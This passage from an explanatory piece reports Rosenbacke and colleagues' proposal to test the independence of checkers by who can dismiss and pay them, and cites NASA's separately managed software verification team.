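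Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing independence more bluntly, by asking who can dismiss the checkers and who pays their pensions. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers know to trust a result less, but not how much less.
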